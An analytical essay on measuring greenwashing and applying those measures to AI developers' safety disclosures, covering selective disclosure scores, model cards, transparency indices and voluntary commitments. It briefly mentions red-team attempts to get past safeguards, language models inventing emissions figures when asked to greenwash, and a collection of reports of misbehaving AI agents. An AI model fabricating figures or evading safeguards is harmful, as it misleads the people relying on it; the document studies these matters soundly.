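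They also tested it on 620 claims that a language model had both written from news articles and labelled. The best version scored 63%, with abstentions counted as failures. A program that always answered "not greenwashing" would have scored 64%, because most of the claims carried that label. Unlike that program, the system gives reasons that a person can check. But its evidence comes from companies' own reports, so it could miss a falsehood that a company repeated consistently.

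In *Enhancing Language Models for Robust Greenwashing Detection*, Braun, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to tell whether a company had carried out an action, was planning it, or had left this unclear. Their best model averaged an F1 of about 68% on topics seen in training and 49% on new ones. Some larger commercial models did no better on new topics, but those models dated from 2024, and current ones may well be more capable.

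The drop on new topics matters for AI, because a detector trained on emissions and waste has had no examples of promises about model weights or jailbreaks. Researchers would need new labels from people who understand both the technology and the usual phrasing of safety frameworks. Wilfley and colleagues counted words in OpenAI's articles, a simpler method that doesn't identify commitments. With only twelve frameworks to read in 2025, a few careful people could have labelled every commitment by hand and published how often they disagreed.

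### Rewriting a vague promise

Safe Superintelligence's promise of "making sure our safety always remains ahead" of capabilities has neither a definition of "ahead" nor a consequence for falling behind. A checkable promise about an imaginary Model A might read:

> Before anyone outside our company can use Model A, an independent laboratory will try to get past its safeguards with 50 questions about making nerve agents. The laboratory will finish by 1 March 2027. If Model A gives a usable answer to more than one question, we will withhold it until it passes a new test. We will publish the result either way.

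This promise specifies the model, the test, the threshold, the date and the consequence. A journalist could look for the result on 2 March and would know the company had broken its promise if it released Model A after two usable answers. The promise also meets much of the EU's rule on future claims, but would need a budget and regular checks to meet all of it.

A developer might have good reasons to resist this much detail. Tests of AI models go out of date quickly, and a company that has promised a particular test may keep using it after it stops being informative. If the questions became public, the company could train the model to refuse those 50 questions and little else. The laboratory could keep the questions secret, and the company could promise to announce and explain any change to the test before running the new version. That would preserve some flexibility without returning to a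 promise as vague as "always remains ahead".

The rewritten promise could still be a weak one. Suppose Model A's safeguards fail on 5% of such questions, independently of one another. The chance of at most one failure in 50 is

0.95⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴⁹ ≈ 0.28

So a model that would give a persistent attacker a usable answer to about one in 20 questions has a 28% chance of passing. The threshold is clear, but a reader needs this calculation to see that a pass would prove little.

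Specific statements can also be trivial. If the company with a cheap talk score of 0.65 added ten precise paragraphs about new light bulbs in its offices, its score would fall to 0.43 without any change to its main commitments. Bingler and colleagues argue against simple keyword searches by citing research showing that companies adjust their wording when they know algorithms will read it. But companies could learn to write for the cheap talk index too.

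Specific statements can also be false. In *Judging It, Washing It* (2025), researchers had language models greenwash companies' climate disclosures. Even when the instructions required accuracy, several responses invented percentages for emissions cuts and descriptions of actions. A classifier that rewards detail could rate such a response above an honest but vague original. The researchers expected a careful reader or auditor to catch the inventions, but that is realistic only if that person can see the underlying records.

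Even if the company fully kept its promise about Model A and the test was good, the result would cover only nerve agents. It would give no information about whether Model A could help someone attack a power grid.

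## Finding what a report leaves out

Readers will probably miss a gap in a safety report, such as the lack of any test about power grids, unless they have a list of what the report should cover. Researchers who study companies' environmental reports have drawn up such lists, and one widely used measure also accounts for how much the missing items matter.

### Counting indicators and weighing them

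Marquis and Toffel, in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, devised the measure to study 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. They published the final version in 2016 with a third author, Zhou. Their data came from Trucost, a firm that estimates companies' environmental damage and sells its analyses to investors, governments and researchers. Trucost works in three steps:

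1. It divides a company's revenue among 464 industries and uses official pollution registries to work out which indicators apply, such as water use or arsenic releases.
2. It searches the company's reports and website and counts the indicators for which the company gives a worldwide figure. A company that admits to releasing arsenic but doesn't say how much gets no credit.
3. It estimates the quantity of each pollutant from the company's revenue in each industry, then multiplies that by a damage cost, such as $31 per ton of greenhouse gas.

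These steps supply the inputs for two ratios and the difference between them:

absolute disclosure ratio = relevant indicators disclosed / all relevant indicators

weighted disclosure ratio = estimated damage from the disclosed indicators / estimated damage from all relevant indicators

selective disclosure = absolute ratio − weighted ratio

Marquis and Toffel illustrate this with a railroad that discloses 22 of its 27 relevant pollutants. Its absolute ratio is 22/27, or 0.81. Those 22 pollutants cause only 51% of its estimated damage, so its selective disclosure is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A reader who only counted pollutants would think the railroad had disclosed about four-fifths of its damage instead of about half.

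A quicker way to get the same answer is to subtract the share of indicators the company left out from the share of damage it left out. The railroad omitted 49% of the damage and 19% of the indicators, which again gives 0.30.

The score can run from nearly −1 to nearly 1. In an extreme example, a company discloses 99 of 100 indicators and scores 0.98, because the one it omits represents 10,000 times as much damage as each of the others. If it disclosed only that indicator, it would score −0.98.

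The average across the real companies was −0.10, so they tended to disclose their more damaging impacts slightly more fully than their less damaging ones. That doesn't necessarily mean they were open. A cement producer that publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions will score well below zero, because those gases cause most of its damage.

A score of zero is even harder to interpret, because a company can get it by disclosing everything (1 − 1) or nothing (0 − 0). Marquis and Toffel got nearly identical results when they repeated their analysis without the silent companies, so this ambiguity had little effect on their study of what discourages selective disclosure. Anyone judging a single company should look at both ratios as well as the difference.

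### Omissions and empty entries

*Quantifying firm-level greenwashing* (Lublóy, Keresztúri and Berlinger, 2025), a review of 111 studies, describes a measure used by Huang and Huang (2020) that needs no damage estimates. Researchers record whether a company disclosed anything on each of 20 topics that Chinese companies should cover in their environmental reports, including energy use, wastewater and major accidents. They mark each disclosure as substantive if it contains facts, cases or figures, and as symbolic if it is only a general description that would be hard to verify.

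omission = 100 × (1 − topics disclosed / topics required)

symbolic share = 100 × topics disclosed symbolically / topics disclosed

greenwashing score = √(omission × symbolic share)

Suppose a company covers 15 of the 20 topics, six of them only in generalities. Its omission score is 25, its symbolic share is 40, and its greenwashing score is √1,000, or about 32.

Because the greenwashing score multiplies its two parts, it is 0 whenever either part is 0. If the company adds five empty paragraphs about the missing topics, its omission and greenwashing scores both fall to 0, even though 11 of its 20 entries are now empty talk. A company that left out 19 topics and gave solid figures for the remaining one would also score 0. Reporting the two parts separately is safer.

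Lublóy and colleagues also object that the measure gives every topic the same weight in every industry, so a bank that omits wastewater is penalized as much as a paper mill that does. They add that scoring reports by hand is slow and partly subjective, and that a company may describe a topic briefly because it hardly applies to its business.

### What the scores leave open

The Trucost measure does distinguish the bank from the paper mill, but Lublóy and colleagues point out that Trucost keeps the details of its damage estimates private and isn't transparent about how it chooses relevant indicators. The measure also gives a company credit for publishing a figure whether or not the figure is right, so a railroad that understated its methane emissions by 90% would get as much credit as one that measured them properly.

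Their most serious objection is that the score ignores how much a company pollutes. If the railroad halved its emissions of all 27 pollutants and disclosed the same 22, its disclosed damage and its total damage would both fall by half, and its score would stay at 0.30. That is reasonable for a measure of selective disclosure, since the railroad would still be leaving out about half of its damage. It becomes a problem when researchers use the score to measure greenwashing in the broad sense, because the railroad would deserve a better reputation after cutting its emissions.

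Nor does a high score prove intent. Marquis and Toffel acknowledge that managers may sometimes leave out important figures through inattention.

One study in the review used no weights. Xia and colleagues (2023) compared companies' reports with official records of environmental penalties, and counted a company as greenwashing if its report left out a penalty. This is a strong test because the omitted fact is specific and certain. However, Lublóy and colleagues note that it has little use in countries with strict disclosure rules and a free press, where companies typically disclose all their penalties.

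### Cleaner projects, dirtier companies

A company can also mislead by choosing which of its activities a figure covers. In the 1990s the US Department of Energy set up a voluntary registry where companies could report cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions. A company could report on the whole firm or a single project, set the project's boundaries, and choose the baseline for measuring the cut.

*Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) compared the emissions cuts that electric utilities reported with their actual emissions. As a group, the utilities that took part in the reporting claimed reductions while their emissions rose, and emissions fell among those that did not take part.

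This doesn't prove that any of the projects were fake. A utility that sells more electricity can make one plant more efficient and still burn more coal overall. But growth alone isn't enough to defend the registry, because Kim and Lyon also found that participation had no significant effect on how a company's carbon intensity, its emissions relative to output, changed over time.

In a second study, Kim and Lyon (2014), in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, looked at 54 participating utilities from 1995 to 2003. They measured each one's exaggeration as

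*X* = (*R* − *A*) / *R*

where *R* is the reduction that the company reported and *A* is the reduction it actually achieved. If emissions rose, *A* is negative. Suppose a utility reports a cut of 100,000 tons from one project while its total emissions rise by 300,000 tons. Then *X* = (100,000 + 300,000) / 100,000 = 4. If its total emissions had instead fallen by 150,000 tons, *X* would be −0.5, and the utility would have understated its achievement.

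Many of the utilities understated their environmental performance. Kim and Lyon call this brownwashing, and suggest that some managers played down environmental spending because they expected investors to object to the cost. So although the group's total was misleading, we can't assume that any particular utility exaggerated.

Kim and Lyon could make these comparisons because the utilities had to report their fuel use to a different federal agency. A company officer had to certify those filings, and false ones could bring significant penalties. Power plants captured hardly any carbon at the time, so the researchers could calculate emissions from the fuel burned.

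AI developers also choose the boundaries of what they report. Suppose a new chatbot gives a harmful answer to 2 in every 10,000 dangerous requests, down from 10 for the previous version. The developer can truthfully announce an 80% improvement. But if the number of dangerous requests has grown tenfold, the total number of harmful answers has doubled. Readers can't work that out unless they know how many such requests the company receives.

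*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which covers cases of misuse that the company disrupted, including a surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Publishing such cases is useful and shows that the company doesn't disclose only good news, but a list of disrupted cases can't establish how much misuse the company missed.

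### A system card with two gaps

A system card that covers 18 of 20 risk areas has an absolute disclosure ratio of 0.90. If the two missing areas carry 60% of the total risk, the weighted ratio is 0.40 and the selective disclosure score is 0.50, well above the railroad's. If they carry 20%, the weighted ratio is 0.80 and the score is 0.10.

The card is the same in both cases, so the verdict depends entirely on the weights. Trucost can calculate its weights from tons of pollutants, but AI risk has no agreed unit. Someone who worries mainly about engineered pandemics would score the same card very differently from someone who worries mainly about fraud, and neither could prove the other wrong.

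The measure doesn't work if every area has the same weight, although equal weights may seem neutral. The two missing areas would then account for exactly 10% of the risk, and the score would be 0. It would be 0 no matter which areas the developer left out, or how many.

The score also depends on how finely the areas are divided. If a reviewer split each of the two missing areas into three narrower ones, the card would cover 18 of 24 areas. The missing areas would still hold 60% of the risk, but the score would drop from 0.50 to 0.35 without any change to the card or the model.

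Reviewers can still work backward from the score to the weights. With two of 20 areas missing, the score passes 0.25 only if those areas carry more than 35% of the risk. A developer and its critics could at least argue about whether 35% is plausible. Reviewers could also publish their weights before reading the card, so that nobody could accuse them of choosing weights to fit a verdict.

### What AI developers leave out

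The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest count of what AI companies disclose, and it scores them on 100 indicators. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. The average was 40.69 out of 100, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each.

The Index works much like an absolute disclosure ratio, because each indicator counts for one point. It also covers far more than safety, with 34 indicators on what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and energy. IBM's score of 95 therefore shows that it was unusually open, but not that it had the best safety evidence.

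Wan and colleagues found that companies usually published plenty of test results for their main models, but often said too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. A model that has already seen the questions can do well on them without being any safer on new ones.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the drop overstates the decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team changed the indicators and set stricter standards for several of them. The mix of companies also changed. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22, and without them the 2025 average would have been about 49. Companies that prepared their own reports for the Index also scored considerably higher, so a score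 partly reflects the effort a company put into taking part.

Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, which a change in scoring can't explain. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, though the new criteria could account for part of the drop.

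*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) looked at 100 model cards, the documents that developers publish to describe their models. Technical categories appeared in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. Marquis and Toffel designed their measure to catch this pattern of disclosing many items but omitting the important ones. Not every developer fits the pattern. The study found extensive safety evaluations in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 and detailed reporting on risks from autonomous behavior in Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4.5.

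Some gaps may also come from the reporting template. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that the original model card template, from 2019, has a place for ethical considerations but none specifically for safety evaluations. A small team that filled in every part of it could therefore leave out safety tests without meaning to hide anything.

Sometimes the whole document is missing or late. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the model became available. The selective disclosure formula gives a company that publishes nothing a score of 0, the same as a company that publishes everything, so a reviewer needs to record separately whether a card existed on the day of release.

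Even a long model card published on time can omit the conditions of a test. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, observe that AI companies often test different things, and that when they report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or settings. Such details can change the meaning of a result. Suppose an attack gets past a model's safeguards 5% of the time. If an attacker can try ten times, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If a card reports "5%" without the number of attempts the testers made, readers can't tell whether the safeguard is fairly strong or weak.

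A standard form would make such gaps easier to spot, because missing answers would show up as blanks. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card for models that anyone can download. Developers would tick boxes for the tools a model can use and the kinds of safety training it received, and would state how far people had checked any feedback that came from another AI model. If developers adopted the form, reviewers would have an agreed list of items to count, but still no agreement on how much each item matters.

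No form or database can reveal a test that the developer never mentioned. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a tool that gathers published results in one place, and acknowledges that the tool lacks results nobody has contributed or collected. If one developer ran eight safety tests and published them all, and another ran ten and published only the eight reassuring ones, their entries could be identical.

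## How outside scrutiny changes what companies disclose

A developer that ran ten safety tests might be less willing to publish only eight if it expected a journalist or a former employee to reveal the other two. Marquis and Toffel designed their measure of selective disclosure to test whether scrutiny has this effect on polluting companies. They reasoned that the most damaging companies attract the most attention and so risk the most by publishing a one-sided report.

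### Dirtier companies, less selective reports

Marquis and Toffel had 15,037 yearly scores for their 4,750 companies. They used regression to relate the scores to each company's estimated environmental damage and to conditions in its home country, adjusting for industry, size, profitability and other differences.

More damaging companies disclosed less selectively. A company one standard deviation more damaging than average scored about 0.10 lower for selective disclosure, a large difference given that the standard deviation of the scores was 0.23.

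The number of environmental groups per million people in the home country had no detectable effect on its own, and neither did civil liberties and political rights, but both strengthened the link between damage and disclosure. Where environmental groups were one standard deviation more common than average, the gap grew from 0.10 to about 0.12. Strong civil liberties widened it by slightly less. The effect is modest, but it would make sense if activists concentrate on the worst polluters and mostly ignore the rest.

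Companies listed on a foreign stock exchange, which usually face stricter reporting rules, had an average selective disclosure score of −0.106, against −0.051 for the rest. The negative scores mean that both groups, on average, disclosed a larger share of their damage than of their indicators, by about 11 and 5 percentage points, so neither was hiding its worst pollutants behind trivial ones. Marquis and Toffel write that companies without a foreign listing engage in selective disclosure "nearly twice as much", but a ratio of two negative scores doesn't mean much. In their regression table, the effect of a foreign listing is only 0.027, about half the gap between the averages.

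### Candor or arithmetic?

The main result may come partly from how the score is calculated. Suppose a cement producer and a software company each have 25 relevant indicators, and each publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions. If those gases cause 80% of the cement producer's damage, it scores 0.04 − 0.80 = −0.76. If they cause 10% of the software company's damage, it scores 0.04 − 0.10 = −0.06. The cement producer looks far less selective, although both companies made the same choice.

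Marquis and Toffel adjusted for broad industry and for whether the home country had ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that made greenhouse gases an obvious thing to report. These adjustments should remove only part of the problem, because one of the industry categories covers electricity, gas and sanitary services, and so can group a coal-burning utility with a water company.

The stronger link in countries with many environmental groups is harder to explain this way, because the arithmetic is the same in every country. Still, scrutiny might only have persuaded heavy emitters to publish one figure, their greenhouse gas emissions. That would be a real effect, but much narrower than general openness. Recalculating the scores without greenhouse gases would help settle this.

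A company can also lower its score by publishing less. The railroad that disclosed 22 of its 27 pollutants scored 0.30. If it stopped publishing 12 minor figures that together covered 3% of its damage, readers would know less, but its score would fall to 10/27 − 0.48 = −0.11.

### What silence implies

Lyon and Maxwell built their mathematical model to work out when pressure makes companies say more and when it makes them say less. In the model, a company has two activities. Each succeeds environmentally with probability *r*, and the managers learn each outcome with probability *θ*. They can publish or withhold what they know, but they can't lie, and they want investors to value the company as highly as possible.

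If hiding failures costs nothing, managers will publish every success they know about and no failures. Suppose *r* = 0.5 and *θ* = 0.8, and consider 100 such activities. Fifty succeed, and managers learn about 40 of those and announce them. They say nothing about the other 60, which consist of 10 successes they haven't learned about and all 50 failures. An investor who hears nothing about an activity should therefore give it a one-in-six chance of having succeeded. The general formula is

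P(success | silence) = *r*(1 − *θ*) / (1 − *θr*)

Silence is a worse sign when managers are well informed. If managers learned only 20% of outcomes, an undisclosed outcome would have a 44% chance of being a success. If they learned every outcome, that chance would be zero, because they would stay silent only about failures.

### Who speaks up and who goes quiet

Lyon and Maxwell then add an activist to their model, who investigates any company that announces one success and says nothing about its other activity. If the managers knew that the other activity had failed, the activist may expose the omission and penalize the company, for instance by organizing a boycott. The activist does not investigate companies that disclose nothing.

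This changes the decision only for a company that knows of one success and one failure. The table applies Lyon and Maxwell's formulas to two such companies, both with *θ* = 0.8. The expected penalty is the chance of punishment times its cost, expressed as a fraction of the difference in value between a success and a failure.

| Expected penalty | Company with *r* = 0.5 | Company with *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
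| 0.10 | Announces only the success | Announces only the success |
| 0.25 | Hides the failure half the time, otherwise reports both | Announces only the success |
| 0.60 | Reports both | Sometimes announces the success, sometimes says nothing |
| 0.80 | Reports both | Says nothing |

Investors don't expect much from the company with *r* = 0.5, so it gains a lot by announcing its success and loses little by admitting its failure. As the penalty rises, it discloses more.

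By contrast, investors already expect the company with *r* = 0.9 to succeed, so announcing a success adds little and admitting a failure hurts. If it says nothing, investors will still give each activity about a 56% chance of having succeeded, even allowing for the possibility that it is hiding something. Staying silent is therefore better for the company than disclosing one success and one failure.

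When penalties are high, the dividing line is *r* = 1/(2 − *θ*), or 0.83 for *θ* = 0.8. Lyon and Maxwell call companies below the line "informed browns" and those above it "uninformed greens". A campaign against greenwashing makes the browns disclose more but can silence the greens. This may be why earlier studies disagreed about whether cleaner companies disclose more.

The line moves up as managers learn more. At *θ* = 0.95 it is about 0.95, so the company with *r* = 0.9 would report both outcomes. Lyon and Maxwell therefore see a case for public policies that encourage companies to adopt environmental management systems, which track a company's environmental impacts. In the model, companies have no reason to adopt one voluntarily, because they could then no longer plead ignorance. An AI developer could have the same reason to avoid a safety test whose result it might not want to publish.

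After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space that their annual reports gave to environmental issues. This fits what Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts for risky companies under sudden scrutiny, although the longer coverage was not necessarily more candid.

The activist's rule of ignoring silent companies is also fairly realistic. At the 2002 Earth Summit, activists denounced BP for advertising its renewable energy, while Exxon, a prominent climate change skeptic, attracted less attention. But under this rule, a company with two failures can avoid punishment by never claiming to be green.

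### Understatement and greenhushing

In *Brownwashing*, a University of Michigan summary of Kim and Lyon's study of 54 electric utilities, Lyon concludes that "companies communicate based on who's watching them most closely". The study found that growing utilities, which needed regulators' approval to expand, tended to exaggerate their emissions cuts. Utilities in states that had opened their electricity markets to competition tended to understate theirs, especially when profits were low and investors might object to green spending.

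Scrutiny from environmentalists reduced the exaggeration. In a state with no members of the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, each 1% of growth was associated with 63% more exaggeration, compared with 23% in a state with average membership. Scrutiny also seemed to reduce understatement, but the evidence for that was weaker.

This looks more encouraging than Lyon and Maxwell's model, in which scrutiny silences some companies. But Kim and Lyon could measure accuracy only for utilities that had chosen to report. Their earlier study found that utilities in states with more Sierra Club members were less likely to join the registry. So environmentalists may have made some reports more accurate and discouraged other utilities from reporting. Because the registry made it easy to mislead, the public didn't necessarily lose much when a utility stayed out.

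More recent surveys suggest that greenhushing, or saying little about environmental performance, is now common. Trellis' *Why 2025 was the Year of Greenhushing* (2025) cites a survey of 75 companies in which 85% had maintained or expanded their sustainability programs, but only 16% had publicly reaffirmed them. It also cites a count showing that the use of sustainability terms in S&P 500 companies' earnings calls fell 76% in three years. In BSR and GlobeScan's *State of Sustainable Business 2026* (2026), a survey of 124 sustainability professionals at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, over 60% said that their company did more than it communicated. Respondents may overestimate their own programs, so the earnings calls are probably better evidence that companies are talking less.

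Formal disclosure has held up better. The Conference Board, a business research group, reported in July 2026 that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025. Among companies with targets for their own direct emissions, 58% had not meaningfully reduced those emissions since 2021. Some quiet companies may therefore have little progress to report.

A survey by the climate consultancy South Pole, which Grist covered, found the most greenhushing among the greenest companies. In environmental services, 88% of companies were saying less about their climate targets, compared with 72% in oil and gas. Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts roughly this pattern, but the survey didn't show that fear of greenwashing accusations caused the difference.

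Companies have other reasons to keep quiet. Trellis describes a large US company that refused publicity for its electric vehicles because, an employee said, "Trump hates EVs." That company feared people who dislike green policies, whereas the activist in the model punishes companies for hiding failures. Better evidence could protect a company from accusations of greenwashing but would do little to protect it from political opponents.

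### Do AI developers respond to criticism?

Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so journalists can follow each of them closely. Organizations such as METR track which developers have published the safety frameworks they promised. Employees may know about tests that outsiders have never heard of, so even one employee who speaks out can greatly increase the chance of exposure. Exposure may still do a developer little harm, because breaking a voluntary commitment brings embarrassment but usually no fine.

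Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard it is to tell whether criticism leads companies to disclose more. On April 2, 2025, shortly after the model's release, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested it beforehand and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later there was still no card, and Fortune reported that Google seemed to have broken promises to the US government and international bodies. The AI newsletter Transformer objected that, without a card, outsiders could not tell whether Google had done any safety evaluations.

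Under Lyon and Maxwell's model, Google's statement that it had run tests should have made its silence about the results look worse, because a developer that says it has run tests can't claim ignorance of what they found. The model would be too harsh here, though, because it doesn't account for ordinary delays, such as a company still writing its report.

An AI governance expert called the six-page card that eventually appeared "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", and it published a longer report in late June. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter in August accusing the company of violating its commitments. They asked it to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable and to name its outside testers, with exact dates.

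Google published more after the criticism began, but it had promised a report before Fortune's article appeared, so it might have published one anyway. Its reply to the lawmakers named the UK's AI Security Institute as a tester, but the statement that Nolan quotes did not include the dates the lawmakers wanted.

Google has continued to publish model cards. Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, includes one for the music model Lyria 3.5, dated July 29, 2026. However, the list doesn't always show when a card first came out. It dates the Gemini 2.5 Pro card June 27, 2025, more than two months after the first version, so readers can't rely on the list to check whether Google now publishes its cards on the day of release.

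OpenAI also published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks late, and Meta's card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's first one. None of these cases shows a developer disclosing less because critics had punished it for an incomplete report, the response the model predicts from companies with good reputations.

The clearest evidence that outside pressure can increase disclosure comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. For its first edition, in 2023, the Index team collected information that companies had already made public. In 2024 it asked companies to submit reports and spent months discussing their practices with them. According to Wan and colleagues, companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. Every company scored in both editions disclosed something new. These companies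 had agreed to take part, and they were responding to direct requests and a public ranking, not to criticism alone.

Anthropic and Mistral both submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, when the team had to collect information itself for six of the 13 companies. Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Anthropic's by 5, though the team had also changed its indicators.

Well-known companies are not always transparent. Among the six companies in all three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid very low rankings but have little incentive to be highly transparent. If so, a ranking could discourage extreme secrecy without pushing companies much beyond average disclosure.

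The Index avoids one weakness of the activist in Lyon and Maxwell's model, because a company earns no points by staying silent. But it only motivates companies that care about their rank, and the very low scores of xAI and Midjourney suggest that not all of them do.

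## Comparing what a company says with what it does

Rankings such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index give a company credit for what it publishes, so a company can score well while behaving badly. Many greenwashing researchers therefore try to directly measure decoupling, the gap between what a company says and what it does. They score each separately, then compare the scores.

### Disclosure minus performance

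The most widely used score comes from Yu and colleagues (2020). Lublóy and colleagues found it in 30 of the 111 studies they reviewed. For disclosure it takes Bloomberg's score for the amount of environmental, social and governance (ESG) data that a company publishes. For performance it takes an ESG rating from the agency Asset4. The two scores have different averages and spreads, so Yu and colleagues converted both to standard deviations from the sample average before subtracting:

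greenwashing score = (disclosure − average disclosure) / standard deviation of disclosure − (performance − average performance) / standard deviation of performance

Suppose disclosure averages 40 with a standard deviation of 10, and performance averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20. A company with 55 for disclosure and 40 for performance scores 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2. In their statistical analysis, Yu and colleagues also subtracted the average score of the company's industry. If that average were 0.8, the company's adjusted score would be 1.2.

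Yu and colleagues treat a positive score as greenwashing because they think a company can hide poor performance behind a large amount of data. But Bloomberg counts data whether or not they make the company look good. If a chemical maker starts publishing all its spills, its disclosure score will rise, and so will its greenwashing score, even though it has become more candid. Marquis and Toffel's measure would probably show less greenwashing, because companies score better on it when they disclose their most damaging impacts.

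The scores also average zero in any sample, so some companies will look like greenwashers even if all of them are honest. If every company became twice as misleading, the average would still be zero.

### Mixed industries and mismatched weights

Yu and colleagues' "peer-relative" score compares each company with the whole sample, not just with others in its industry. Chemical makers may have to report much more than software companies and still get worse ratings, so an ordinary chemical maker would look like a greenwasher beside a software company. Subtracting the industry average corrects for this, but not for scores varying more widely in some industries than in others. Lublóy and colleagues recommend standardizing within each industry, which only two of the 30 studies did. Most of the others adjusted for industry later, in their regressions. That helps a researcher looking for general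 patterns, but not a reader who wants to judge one company by its score.

Another problem is that the disclosure and performance scores each combine many topics into one total and may weight those topics differently. If governance counts for a third of the disclosure score but a fifth of the performance score, part of the gap between the scores comes from the formulas. Yu and colleagues re-weighted the performance ratings to match the disclosure scores. Lublóy and colleagues would have re-weighted the disclosure scores instead, because Asset4's weights reflected what matters in each industry. Only six of the 30 studies mention re-weighting.

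Each score also depends on one agency's opinion of a company, and agencies often disagree. Seventeen of the 30 studies used ratings from Asset4 or its later owners, Thomson Reuters and Refinitiv. It is also unclear whether these ratings measure conduct. Ghitti and colleagues (2023) used a Refinitiv score to represent what companies promise, reasoning that Refinitiv concentrates on commitments, while other researchers used ratings from the same family to represent what companies do.

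A high score is therefore a reason to look more closely at a company, and most other measures in the review provide no stronger evidence. Lublóy and colleagues call these measures hypothetical because they identify companies that might be greenwashing. Only nine of the 111 studies used actual incidents. *Measuring greenwashing* (Bernini, Giuliani and La Rosa, 2023) found the same imbalance in research published from 1990 to 2022.

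### Matching claims with fines and scandals

Xia and colleagues used an incident-based measure that compared companies' reports with official penalties. Ghitti and colleagues flagged a company if its Refinitiv rating was above the median for its industry and year and it had been penalized for at least one environmental violation. In stricter versions, the number of violations or the total fines also had to be above the median.

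The violations are solid evidence, but Lublóy and colleagues object to the score that Ghitti and colleagues compared them with. Companies get higher scores when the media have reported fewer scandals about them, so the method picks out companies that have a bad regulatory record but few reported scandals. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the company made a misleading claim.

RepRisk, a commercial research provider, looks for the claim as well. It scans more than 100,000 public sources each day, excludes what companies say about themselves, and records greenwashing where misleading communication coincides with an environmental problem. One study extracted 15,039 cases of misleading communication from 2010 to 2021, of which 9,952 concerned the environment. The count depends heavily on the method. The EU's securities regulator found 257 cases when it searched RepRisk's descriptions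 for the word "greenwashing", but two experts who read the descriptions found 630.

The Chinese newspaper Southern Weekly has published a list of greenwashing companies every year since 2009. The list covers companies that failed to do what they promised, which is close to the definition of decoupling, but it had only nine names in 2022.

All these measures include only incidents that somebody noticed, so a company that inspectors and journalists watch closely will have more recorded incidents than an equally bad company that they ignore.

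Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a rough equivalent of an incident database for AI. It collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks for users. The reports are unverified and come from public posts. A language model sorted them and rated 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Comparing developers by the number of reports would be unfair without usage figures, because products with more users tend to produce more complaints.

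### Promises to the White House

A more direct approach is to check whether developers kept their commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments that 15 of them made in 2023 and Apple made in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, and reporting on safety.

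The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company has a program to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers independently scored every company, and the whole team settled disagreements.

| Company | Share of 30 indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
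| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. If each said yes about 53% of the time, roughly the average final score, they would agree on about half the scores by chance, which would make Cohen's kappa only about 0.5. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments. For example, it is hard to say what counts as "advancing privacy".

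Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The results section gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes average 17%.) They did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, at 92%, partly because companies without models that generate these got full marks.

Wang and colleagues based these figures only on what the companies themselves had published, so the figures measure disclosure rather than performance. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that kept its excellent security secret would get the same score as one with no security. Anyone who used these scores as the performance half of Yu and colleagues' formula would be subtracting one measure of disclosure from another.

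Wang and colleagues also scored generously, giving companies credit for helpful steps even when their other conduct conflicted with those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A measure of decoupling should detect such contradictions.

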